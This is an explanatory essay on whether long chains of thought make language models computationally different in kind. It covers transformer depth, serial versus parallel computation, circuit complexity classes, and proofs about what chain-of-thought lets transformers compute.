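# Does taking many sequential reasoning steps make an AI system different in kind from one that takes few?

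## What is a sequential reasoning step, and what would count as a difference in kind?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it can answer immediately, or it can first write pages of working in which each line builds on earlier ones. Since 2024, AI companies have trained models specifically to write such working, which can now run to tens of thousands of words. Whether this makes them a new kind of system, or the same kind with more time, depends on what counts as a step and what "different in kind" means. Settling either requires some understanding of how the models produce text.

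### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier positions in the text to each list, then does further arithmetic on each list separately. A layer can work on all positions at once, but it cannot start until the previous layer has finished. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the system picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

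After writing a token, the system adds it to the text and runs the layers again to produce the next one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats this loop as one large circuit, made of many copies of the same network in a row, each taking the outputs of all the earlier copies as part of its input. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and reads back as it continues. Within one forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, so layer 1 cannot use a result computed at layer 80. In a standard transformer, the result can reach layer 1 only if the model writes it as a token, which layer 1 then receives on the next pass. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 − 9 that has already written "408" can start the subtraction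 at layer 1 of the next pass.

### Total work and serial depth

Ten people can address a hundred wedding invitations in about a tenth of the time one person needs, because no envelope depends on another. A treasure hunt with a hundred clues, each hidden where the previous clue points, may take as much total effort, but ten people will finish it only slightly sooner than one person would.

Computer scientists distinguish total work, the number of operations, from serial depth, the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each must wait for the one before. Serial depth limits how fast a computation can finish, no matter how many processors are available. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with Sudoku. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy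 ones, because a solver can fill in their blanks independently. The paper criticizes machine learning researchers for usually reporting computation as a single number, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The same ambiguity affects test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. A developer can use it for one long chain or for many chains in parallel. In September 2026 a team of AI agents (models that act through software tools) translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This took a little under two weeks and, according to Anthropic, about six billion output tokens, but dozens of agents produced those tokens, and no single chain was anywhere near that long.

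Anthropic repeated the exercise in November with 1,000 agents, which finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), about 750 of them worked on the hardest part by splitting it into 2,418 subtasks, in a tree at most ten levels deep. The agents therefore did a lot of work with modest depth, at least at the level of subtasks. Parallelism does not explain all of the speedup, since the second team also started with 47 lemmas (auxiliary results) from the earlier effort.

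### Layers, tokens and actions

People use "step" to mean at least three things: a layer, a token, and a move in an argument or a task. We can count layers and tokens exactly. For example, a model might have 80 layers and receive a question of 100 tokens.

| Case | Layer operations in total | Longest possible sequence of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token question, one-token answer | 8,000 | 80 |
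| 10,000-token document, one-token answer | 800,000 | 80 |
| 100-token question, 10,000 reasoning tokens, one-token answer | 808,000 | about 800,000 |

Reading a long document and writing a long chain of thought take about the same amount of work by this measure. Only the writing adds depth, because the model processes the whole document in parallel but has to finish each written token before it can start the next.

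A layer is a rough unit because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, it is unclear which operations should count as separate layers. They propose counting elementary operations instead, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Adding four numbers has depth two, because two additions can be done in parallel and a third then combines their results. By this measure, a toy network with two hidden layers of four units each has a depth of 9. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 11,662 per forward pass, of which only 340 comes from the length of the text. Generating ten thousand tokens with that model would permit more than a hundred million elementary operations in a row. Counting operations instead of layers gives larger numbers, but the ratio between the long chain and the short one stays at about ten thousand to one.

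The depth of computation between one written token and the next hardly grows as the chain lengthens. The number of layers stays the same, and each doubling of the text adds only 20 operations to the upper bound on this depth for Gemma 3 27B. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) relates this depth to what a human overseer could read. If written tokens count as readable and the network's internal states do not, the longest unreadable stretch of computation in a standard transformer is proportional to its number of layers. This does not hold for models that loop their internal states through the same layers several times.

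The figure of 800,000 is an upper bound, and the useful depth is often much lower. A model that lists the squares of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 writes thousands of tokens, but it can compute each square without using the earlier ones, so the useful depth is about that of computing one square. Reasoning text also contains connecting words, restatements of the question and fresh attempts that don't build on the failed one before. In a plain-language companion to their paper, Liu and colleagues say that writing tokens gives a transformer the potential for deeper computation, but that this doesn't settle whether a given model uses it.

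They also give an example in which many rounds add little. Diffusion models for text start from noise and repeatedly refine a whole passage, and by a standard measure of text prediction they hardly improve between 32 rounds and 1,024. Counting rounds or tokens gives the depth a system could have used, but it takes an experiment to find out how much of it the system did use.

The third meaning of "step" is looser. A step can be a logical move, such as "x is even, so x² is even", which takes a dozen tokens or so. For an agent, a step is usually an action. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, an engineer's account of using a coding agent, describes a cycle of planning, editing code, running tests, observing the results and repairing failures. One pass through that cycle may include thousands of tokens, and it also includes sequential computation by other programs, such as the test suite.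 An agent's run can therefore be deeper than its token count suggests, because some of the computation happens outside the model.

### Chain lengths in 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers from the GPT-5.5 generation, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. It recommends that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Developers can shorten or lengthen the same model's chain of reasoning with an effort setting, which on some models goes down to "none". OpenAI's specifications for a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, give a limit of 128,000 output tokens. If that model had 80 layers, the maximum depth for one response would be a little over ten million layers.

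Chains do not always get longer with each generation of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that Astra scores 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on an internal test of long professional projects while using 22% fewer output tokens. Chain length is therefore a poor guide to which of two models is more capable. It is more informative when the model stays the same and only the chain varies.

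Agents run for much longer than single responses. In late 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours, compacting its session whenever the text approached the maximum it could take in. The chain of steps continues after compaction, but whatever the compacted version leaves out can no longer affect later steps unless the agent saved it elsewhere. In the Codex experiment, a later model built a design tool from an empty folder in about 25 hours, using some 13 million tokens. OpenAI does not split that number into tokens read and tokens written, so it should not be taken as a chain of 13 million steps. Larger projects grow mostly by adding agents that work in parallel. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports a prototype operating system that took eight days and more than 1,000 subagents.

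### The claim that long chains are different

The best-known statement of the claim is in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He estimated that models at the time could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, and asked what would happen if they could use millions. Assuming that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, he equated hundreds of tokens with a few minutes of thought, hundreds of thousands with a working week, and millions with several months. (At that rate, one million tokens is about four weeks.) He argued that even if models were no smarter per token, the gain would be like giving a smart person months instead of minutes to work on a problem.

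Aschenbrenner's forecast depended on models gaining new skills as well as writing for longer. Models in 2024 went astray or got stuck when they wrote at length. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward) might teach them the missing skills of correcting errors, planning, and searching over possible solutions.

The chapter also contains an estimate that fits badly with the analogy with minutes and months of human work. It cites a 2021 result by Jones on the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computation during play made up for a tenfold cut in training. If language models behaved similarly, Aschenbrenner reckoned, 10,000 times more test-time compute might be worth 1,000 times more training compute, or very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But a steady trade-off between the two suggests a difference in degree, because it implies that a larger model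 could get the same results from a shorter chain. The analogy with human time suggests instead that some things can't be done in five minutes, however clever the person is.

The forecast about quantity has held up well. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* recounts that OpenAI's o1 was reasoning for thousands of tokens before the end of 2024, and the Codex run of 13 million tokens followed within two years of the essay. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's scorecard of the predictions, calls Aschenbrenner's general method of counting orders of magnitude "unusually well calibrated". It is much harder to judge whether such runs are equivalent to months of human thought. The Codex agent's design tool worked, though its author described it as neither perfect nor ready for production. Models have also improved token for token since 2024, so no such run can show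 how much of its result came from its length.

Liu and colleagues reach a related conclusion from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They argue that progress in reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of physical systems needs more serial computation, and that more parallel computation cannot replace it. Others object that longer chains are just more of the same, or that the text in them is not reasoning at all.

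### Three senses of "difference in kind"

The dispute is hard to settle while "different in kind" can mean several things, and at least three are in use.

In the strictest sense, a difference in kind means that long chains solve problems that short chains cannot. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with balls in a box. For a single ball, a formula that reflects its path off the walls directly gives its position after ten seconds. With five balls, each collision depends on the earlier ones, so computing the state at step 100 requires the state at step 99. If a widely believed but unproved conjecture is right, some problems of this type have no efficient parallel shortcut. A model that takes too few steps would then fail on them in general, however well it was trained, though it might still get many particular cases right.

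Someone who cares about measured performance may look instead for a sharp change at some chain length, but a token limit can easily produce one. OpenAI warns in its guide that a response can hit its limit before the user receives any visible answer. A model that needs 30,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem therefore scores nothing under a limit of 25,000 and may get full marks under 35,000. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that fixed budgets cut off the longest and hardest tasks first. Although the score on a single problem can jump in this way, the problems in a benchmark may need many different lengths of reasoning, so the jumps happen at different limits and the average can rise quite smoothly. A threshold would support a difference in kind only if it appeared at a similar length in many tasks and wasn't just the result of a token limit.

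The remaining sense of a difference in kind concerns behaviour that is absent from short chains. The Codex agent ran tests on its own code, found failures and repaired them before moving on. A model that answers in one token has no earlier step to correct, so its lack of self-correction is trivial. Stronger evidence would be a model that never checked its work in chains of 500 tokens, despite having room to, but regularly did so in chains of 50,000.

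## Are there problems that cannot be solved in few steps?

If long chains of thought solve problems that short ones cannot, and do so because of their depth, then some problems must need many sequential steps. Whether such problems exist is a question about computation in general, which complexity theorists were studying decades before language models. The question is harder to answer than it looks because many tasks that people do one step at a time have shortcuts.

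### Shortcuts through long sequences

Someone who adds 1,024 numbers on a calculator performs 1,023 additions one after another, because each needs the total so far. A large group can finish sooner by splitting the numbers into pairs and adding all the pairs at once. That leaves 512 sums, which the group pairs up to get 256, then 128, and after ten rounds a single number remains. The group still performs 1,023 additions, but the depth, or number of sequential steps, is only 10.

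Working in parallel can greatly reduce the number of sequential steps even for following pointers, which looks like a less promising case. Imagine a million numbered boxes and a table that gives, for each box, the number of the box to open next. The obvious way to find out where 1,024 moves lead from box 1 is to look up 1,024 entries in order, because each entry determines which one to read next. But a million people could each take one box and work out where two moves lead from it, producing a table of two-move jumps. Applying that table to itself gives a table of four-move jumps, and by the tenth round of doubling the table gives 1,024-move jumps. The depth falls from 1,024 to 10, although the group makes about ten million lookups in total.

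The method works because the table for 1,024 moves is no larger than the table for one. Monthly updates to a bank balance have the same property. A month's interest and deposit turn a balance of x into ax + b, and a thousand such months, even with different rates and deposits, still amount to multiplying by one number and adding another.

The trick fails when the description of many steps grows too large to write down. This can happen with a network of logic gates, each of which outputs 0 or 1 depending on the outputs of earlier gates. If 50 wires carry signals from one stage to the next, they can carry 2⁵⁰ different patterns, about a quadrillion, and a table of jumps would need a row for each. Evaluating the network gate by gate is easy, but nobody knows a general method that takes far fewer rounds without an impractically large number of processors.

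### Circuits, size and depth

Theorists use these networks, called Boolean circuits, as a source of hard problems and a model of parallel computers. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which corresponds to total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

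Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every input length takes a family of circuits, one per length. Theorists usually require that one simple program, using very little memory, can print any circuit in the family. Liu and colleagues explain that without this condition, finding the circuit could itself take a huge amount of computation, and a shallow circuit would only look like a fast method.

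A circuit of depth three can compute any yes-or-no function by comparing the input with every pattern for which the answer is yes, so a limit on depth alone doesn't make any such function impossible to compute. But with 100 input bits there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, more than 10³⁰, and the circuit can be too large to build. The interesting question is which problems have circuits that are both shallow and of polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

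Four classes of problem matter most for the debate about sequential steps:

| Class | Depth for inputs of length n | Depth at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Constant | The same as at n = 10 | Which of two candidates got more votes? |
| NC1 | Proportional to log n | 20 | In what order are five cards after n given shuffles? |
| NC | A fixed power of log n | 400, if the power is 2 | Where do n pointers in a row lead? |
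| P | No limit except polynomial total time | A million or more | What does a given circuit output? |

Here log n is the number of times you must halve n to reach 1. Each class contains the ones above it in the table.

In TC0 a gate may have any number of inputs, and circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates make counting easy enough that a circuit can add n numbers at constant depth, so the ten rounds of pairwise addition were more than necessary. Constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute a majority without these gates. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) uses this proved limit to classify a puzzle whose only difficulty is comparing two counts.

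Circuits for NC1 use gates with at most two inputs. In the shuffling example, which Liu and colleagues give in more mathematical terms, two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, so a circuit can combine n shuffles in pairs, like the numbers above. Another NC1 problem is to evaluate a logical formula, such as (a AND b) OR (NOT c). Even a lopsided formula, with a path of operations nearly as long as the formula itself, has a shallow equivalent. A formula differs from a circuit only in using each intermediate result once. If results can be reused, no one knows how to make the evaluation shallow.

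NC contains every problem whose depth is a fixed power of log n, including solving systems of linear equations. NC stands for "Nick's Class", after the theorist Nicholas Pippenger. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, whatever the depth.

### Why one shortcut would serve for all of P

The circuit value problem is to work out what a given circuit outputs on given inputs. A computer can solve it by evaluating the gates one at a time, each after the gates that feed it. In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that the problem is P-complete. This means that it is in P and that every other problem in P can be translated into it in a way that is easy to do in parallel.

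To translate any program into a circuit, we write out the computer's memory after each step as a row of bits. On a simple enough computer, each bit depends only on a few neighbouring bits in the row before, by the same rule at every position, so a small fixed group of gates can compute it. If the program runs for T steps, about T² copies of this group form a circuit that gives the program's answer. Because the copies are identical and regularly arranged, separate processors can write out the parts of the circuit at the same time.

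Suppose someone finds a way to evaluate any circuit of m gates at a depth of (log m)². They could then solve any other problem in P by translating it into a circuit and evaluating that circuit. A program that takes n³ steps becomes a circuit of about n⁶ gates. The logarithm of n⁶ is six times log n, so the evaluation has a depth of about 36(log n)². The translation is also shallow, so the original problem is in NC. The same argument applies to every problem in P, whatever the power of n, so NC would equal P. Therefore, if even one problem in P lies outside NC, no P-complete problem has a fast parallel method.

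Predicting even a very small system can be P-complete. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. A table with eight entries gives each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell many steps ahead is P-complete. But a rule with an equally small table, in which a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its neighbours was 1, has a large shortcut. After 1,024 steps, each cell depends on just two cells of the starting row, those 1,024 places to its left and right. Both systems look equally sequential when run one step at a time, and it takes mathematical analysis to find that one has a shortcut.

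Checking a finished computation takes very few sequential steps, even when producing it takes many. If someone proposes a value for every gate in a circuit, separate processors can confirm in one round that each gate agrees with its inputs. One could therefore guess all the values at once and check them, but the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of gates. Liu and colleagues point out the same trade-off for predicting a sequence of events.

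### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues build their hypothesis on these classes in a paper presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They call a problem "parallel" if it belongs to NC, which they write as TC, and "inherently serial" if it doesn't. They hypothesize that many important tasks in machine learning are inherently serial, and they name four: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

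Results like the one on Rule 110 make the case for cellular automata as strong as it can be without a proof that NC and P differ. The case for mechanics is similar. Fredkin and Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can act as logic gates, so predicting the balls' motion is in general at least as hard as evaluating a circuit. Liu and colleagues apply this to video. A model that keeps track of every object can compute the next frame with one small update. But if a ball rolls out of view and the model has kept no record of its motion, it has to replay everything that has happened to the ball since it was last visible.

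Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about decisions using a specially built game. The player sees a circuit, its inputs, and a separate chain of gates that all output 1. The player commits to either the circuit or the chain, then picks gates from it. If every chosen gate outputs 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest one, and otherwise it is zero. A good player therefore chooses the circuit only when it has a gate with output 1 that is deeper than the chain is long. An observer could estimate the depth of the deepest such gate by running parallel games with chains of many lengths and watching the player's choices. But Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that even roughly estimating this depth is P-complete. So if NC and P differ, every shallow decision rule will do arbitrarily badly in some of these games, for instance earning less than 1% of the possible reward. The theorem doesn't show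 how often real decisions resemble the game.

The argument about mathematical questions is looser. Liu and colleagues note that one can draw a school word problem as a graph of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and that this graph resembles a circuit whose gates add and multiply. Evaluating such circuits is P-complete in general. One could write word problems of any length that encode such circuits, but actual school problems take only a few steps, so the resemblance doesn't establish that the questions people ask are hard to parallelize.

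### Many rounds without much depth

Liu and colleagues also prove that running a system for many successive rounds can add almost no depth to its computation. Their theorem concerns diffusion models, which refine noise into an image or an answer. If one pass of the network is in TC0, then under certain assumptions the whole process can only solve problems in TC0, even with infinitely many rounds.

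The proof starts from a known bound on how far a diffusion model's output can differ from what it was trained to produce. After T rounds the error is at most

c × (d(log T)³ / T + ε√(log T)),

where c is a constant, d measures the dimension of the set of possible solutions, and ε is the network's average error on its training task. The first term shrinks quickly as T grows. If d stays fixed and ε is small enough, there is one number of rounds, perhaps a thousand, that brings the error below one half for problems of every size. A thousand passes of constant depth still have constant depth. To remove the remaining randomness, Liu and colleagues run many copies with fixed random seeds and take a majority vote. They prove that suitable seeds exist for each input length, but finding them may take exponential time. The theorem therefore places these problems in a looser version of TC0, without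 the requirement that a simple program can print the circuits.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive, so it leaves open much of what text-diffusion models might do in practice. The network must be well trained at the standard task of removing noise, because a network trained for something else could carry out any computation over the rounds. The dimension of the solutions also must not grow too fast with the size of the problem, which fits a single choice among fixed answers better than a long text.

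Liu and colleagues collect other researchers' measurements, which fit the theorem. Image quality stops improving at about 300 rounds, and estimates of distance from a photograph change little between 5 rounds and 100.

### Does a hard Sudoku have no shortcut?

Liu and colleagues write of the hard puzzle in their Sudoku example that "no algorithm can shortcut the process." Taken literally, this is false. A standard grid has 81 cells, so there are finitely many puzzles, and a circuit of small fixed depth could store the answers to all of them. Another circuit could try every way of filling the blanks in parallel. A puzzle with 60 blanks has 9⁶⁰ possible fillings, or about 10⁵⁷, and each is quick to check because the circuit can examine every row, column and box separately.

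Both circuits are too large to build. The classes above describe how depth and size grow with the input, so no puzzle of fixed size can show that a problem lies outside NC. The question applies to Sudoku only if the board can keep growing, to 16 × 16, 25 × 25 and so on. But Sudoku on boards of every size is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. No one knows a polynomial-time method for it. According to Liu and colleagues, the main obstacle for problems beyond P is the exponential total amount of computation, and serial depth matters less. Sudoku is therefore a poor example of an inherently serial problem even when the board can grow.

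Sudoku illustrates how one method of solving can require many sequential steps. A person who only writes in digits that the grid already forces will find many at once in an easy puzzle, but must work through a long sequence of them in a hard one. Another method might need a shorter sequence.

### What is proved, and what is only believed

Some problems are provably outside NC, the class of problems solvable by shallow, polynomial-size circuits that a simple program can print. Theorists have known since the 1960s that certain problems need exponential time. An ordinary computer can simulate a polynomial-size circuit gate by gate in polynomial time, so those problems cannot be in NC. But they don't show that longer chains can solve more problems, because no chain of polynomial length can solve them either. A problem in P but outside NC would show this, but nobody has proved that one exists.

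Nobody has proved even that logarithmic depth is more powerful than constant depth. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, lists whether TC0 equals NC1 as open in August 2026, and adds that proving them different would be the first separation of TC0 from a standard class above it. The best known lower bounds are very weak. In 1997 Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a majority-gate circuit of depth d needs at least about n raised to the power 1 + 2.41⁻ᵈ wires to decide whether the number of 1s in its n-bit input is odd. For a million inputs at depth 3, that is under three million wires. To put a problem outside TC0, someone would have to prove that it needs more than polynomially many wires at every constant depth.

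A much weaker-looking bound would be enough. Allender and Koucký showed in 2010 that TC0 and NC1 differ if evaluating formulas takes at least n¹·⁰¹ wires at every constant depth. Any other fixed exponent above 1 would also be enough, but the exponent in the 1997 bound approaches 1 as the depth increases. A proof also faces a known obstacle. TC0 circuits can generate bits that are believed to be indistinguishable from random ones, and many standard arguments about the limits of circuits would break that kind of cryptography if they worked on TC0.

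### What the AI proofs of autumn 2026 changed

AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but none of the best-known results settles whether TC0 equals NC1 or whether NC equals P.

In October OpenAI released proofs on 372 open problems. Of the results that the theorist Lance Fortnow picks out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the closest to the question of depth shows that programs with very little memory can't solve more problems by making random choices. Everything such programs can compute was already known to be in NC, so the result doesn't help determine which problems lie outside NC.

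The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month is about the total number of steps, though it is easier to mistake for a result about depth. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2 to the power cn steps in total, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm lowers the exponent to roughly n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

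A circuit can solve 3-SAT in constant depth by testing all 2ⁿ combinations of values at once, but it needs exponentially many gates. The new algorithm reduces the total work, though by far too little to make it polynomial. The NC versus P question is whether work that is already polynomial can always be rearranged into few rounds. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't settle that either way, and the theory of P-completeness never relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Still, many hardness results had assumed that hypothesis, so its refutation is a reason for caution about relying on NC ≠ P, which is also unproven.

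Other results set lower limits on circuit size. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.5n gates as the highest limit that anyone had proved for a problem in P. Two outside researchers then noticed a better one in an OpenAI paper of 24 November on matrix multiplication. It shows that a circuit needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive a, to tell whether all the items in a list are different (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*). Ryan Williams of MIT, one of the two, told New Scientist that the subject had been essentially a black hole for research since the early 1970s (Infobae, *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática*, 2026). Yet a circuit can solve this problem at constant depth, by comparing every pair of items at once and combining the results. A lower limit on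 size may therefore leave open how much depth a problem needs.

The proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic released in November with a computer check in Lean, is the result closest to this subject. It concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. VP contains the polynomials that such circuits can compute with polynomially many gates, as long as the degree is not too high. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls the proof the field's most important result of the year so far. He adds that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones.

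Fortnow also mentions an older result that any VP circuit has an equivalent with a depth of about (log n)². So in this algebraic setting a shallow equivalent always exists, and the counterpart of NC = P is true. The limit on the degree is essential, since squaring a number n times in a row raises it to the power 2ⁿ. Still, the result shows that a calculation can look like a long chain without being inherently serial. It also weakens the argument about word problems, because a long calculation that mostly adds, and seldom multiplies one unknown by another, has a low degree and so a shallow equivalent.

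Fortnow's post is also good evidence about NC versus P. It treats as unproved the statement that circuits of polynomial size and depth (log n)² cannot count the solutions of NP problems. That counting task is at least as hard as anything in P, so the statement would have followed immediately from a proof that some problem in P has no circuits of polynomial size and NC depth, even without the condition about a simple program. It seems that in late November 2026 theorists could not yet rule out shallow circuits even for problems that look far harder than those in P. On 3 December, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there were no good approaches to the related question of P versus NP, since a proof has to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails.

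### Worst cases and growing inputs

If NC and P differ, no shallow method can solve every instance of a P-complete problem, but one might still solve most of them. A row of Rule 110 that starts with all 0s stays that way forever, so its state a million steps ahead is easy to predict. An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is, so a circuit's answer may be settled long before signals have travelled along its longest path. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that parallel methods may cover most cases that arise in practice, and that an approximate answer is often good enough. Their decision game shows that approximation doesn't always help, but that result also applies only to the worst case.

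The theorems also describe growth, so they only loosely limit the number of steps at any particular size. For a million inputs, (log n)⁵ is about 3 million, so a method can count as "parallel" in theory and still take more rounds than there are inputs. A problem outside NC can also allow useful speedups. For example, a computer can advance Rule 110 ten steps at a time. After ten steps, the middle 10 cells in a block of 30 depend only on that block's starting state, so the computer can look them up in a table of all 2³⁰ possible blocks, about a billion entries. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they write that predicting Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence. NC ≠ P would rule out using a table of reasonable size in this way to reduce a million steps to a few hundred.

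The theorems about constant depth apply to each finished neural network separately, because its number of layers stays fixed while its inputs grow without limit. Developers can respond to harder problems by building deeper networks. In a comment on Computational Complexity (2025), a reader estimates from public data that the number of layers has risen roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network.

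## What does a longer chain of thought let a transformer compute?

The classes TC0, NC1 and P describe circuits, but they also apply to language models because a circuit can reproduce everything a transformer does in one forward pass. That circuit's depth limits what the model can compute without writing out intermediate steps.

In one example, five cups labeled A, B, C, D and E stand in a row, and each of n swaps exchanges the cups in two positions. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, then swapping 2 and 5 gives BECDA, and then swapping 1 and 3 gives CEBDA. The task is to name the cup in position 1 after all n swaps.

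### One forward pass as a shallow circuit

Suppose a transformer has read the list and must answer with its next token. Each layer begins with attention. For each position, the layer computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. A small network then does further arithmetic on each position separately.

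Theorists usually assume that each number inside the model has a few times log n bits, just enough to number the positions in the text. If n is a million tokens, 20 bits are enough. A calculation on two such numbers has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, which is about n², so a circuit can look up the result in a table of polynomial size. With such tables, a circuit can compute the scores and the small network's output at a depth that doesn't grow with n.

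The weighted average is harder because it combines up to n numbers, and a table of all their combinations would be far too large. But majority gates let a circuit add n numbers at constant depth, and separate parts of the circuit can do this for all positions simultaneously. For example, if each layer becomes a circuit 30 gates deep, 80 layers become a circuit 2,400 gates deep, whether the list has ten swaps or a million. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that make this argument precise. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, and this limit doesn't depend on any conjecture.

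The limit depends on the precision of the transformer's numbers. If the number of bits stays constant as the text grows, the limit tightens to AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve without majority gates. Such a transformer can't tell whether a long input contains an odd number of 1s. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that constant precision is the more realistic assumption. They point out that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, used a 16-bit format with no number between 256 and 258, so it couldn't give exactly equal weight to 257 tokens.

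### Why five cups are harder than four

A circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, so log n rounds are enough to follow the cups. One forward pass could handle lists of every length only if the number of rounds stayed constant. Counting the swaps helps a little, since an odd number, for example, rules out half of the 120 possible final orders. But no count of the individual swaps is enough to determine where the cups end up, because the sequence of the swaps matters. Doing the three swaps above in reverse order leaves ECADB instead of CEBDA.

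In 1986 David Barrington proved that following five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1. He built logic gates out of shuffles. We can do a shuffle X, then a shuffle Y, then undo X, then undo Y. If we skip X, and so don't undo it, then undoing Y cancels Y and the cups return to where they started. The same happens if we skip Y. But if we choose X and Y well, doing both leaves the cups in a new order. The sequence therefore works as an AND gate whose inputs are whether X and Y are included.

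With five cups, the resulting rearrangement can serve as X or Y in a larger sequence, so the gates can be nested to any depth. A NOT gate adds only one shuffle at the end. Each level of AND gates makes the list about four times as long, so a formula of depth log n becomes a list of about n² shuffles. Any shuffle of five cups can be done in at most four swaps, so restricting the game to swaps doesn't make it fundamentally easier.

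With four cups the construction fails, because everything cancels by the third level of nesting, whatever X and Y were. Four cups also have a shortcut, since a few layers of counting by twos and threes recover the final order. Earlier work cited by Li and colleagues shows how a fixed-depth transformer can follow any system that breaks down into counts in this way, which five cups do not.

If some transformer could follow five cups in one pass for lists of every length, TC0 would equal NC1. Most theorists believe these two complexity classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

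Even if the conjecture is true, it may not matter for this problem at practical lengths. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes 20 rounds, and a model with 80 layers has four layers for each round. The theory doesn't rule out such a model following a million swaps in a single pass, although it might never learn to. Evaluating a circuit is a more serious obstacle because no similar shortcut is known.

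### Writing down each arrangement

A model that can write before answering can write down the arrangement after each swap, starting with BACDE, BECDA and CEBDA. At each step, it has to find the latest arrangement and the next swap in the text, then exchange two letters. There are 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. If the list of swaps were a hundred times longer, the only part of each step that would get harder is finding the right place in the list.

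Li and colleagues prove that, with the same approach, a transformer with a small fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's output. For a circuit that computes NOT a and then combines the result with b in an AND gate, the model first writes the value of NOT a as a token. In the next pass, attention fetches that token and b, and the small network computes their AND. Li and colleagues describe writing the token as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero, however many gates it took to compute.

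This construction stores the circuit's wiring in the position encodings, the numbers that represent each token's position in a transformer's input. Each input length needs a different circuit, and therefore a different network. The chain's length corresponds to the number of gates, not the circuit's depth, so a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 20 would take a million tokens, even though most of its gates could have run in parallel.

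A wider network can do more per token. Li and colleagues show that if the lists of numbers inside the transformer can grow polynomially with n, writing T tokens gives it exactly the power of a circuit with T + 1 components, each able to solve any problem in TC0. Each extra token therefore adds a shallow but very wide stage. They also prove, without relying on any conjecture, that at any fixed polynomial chain length these wide transformers solve more problems than narrow ones.

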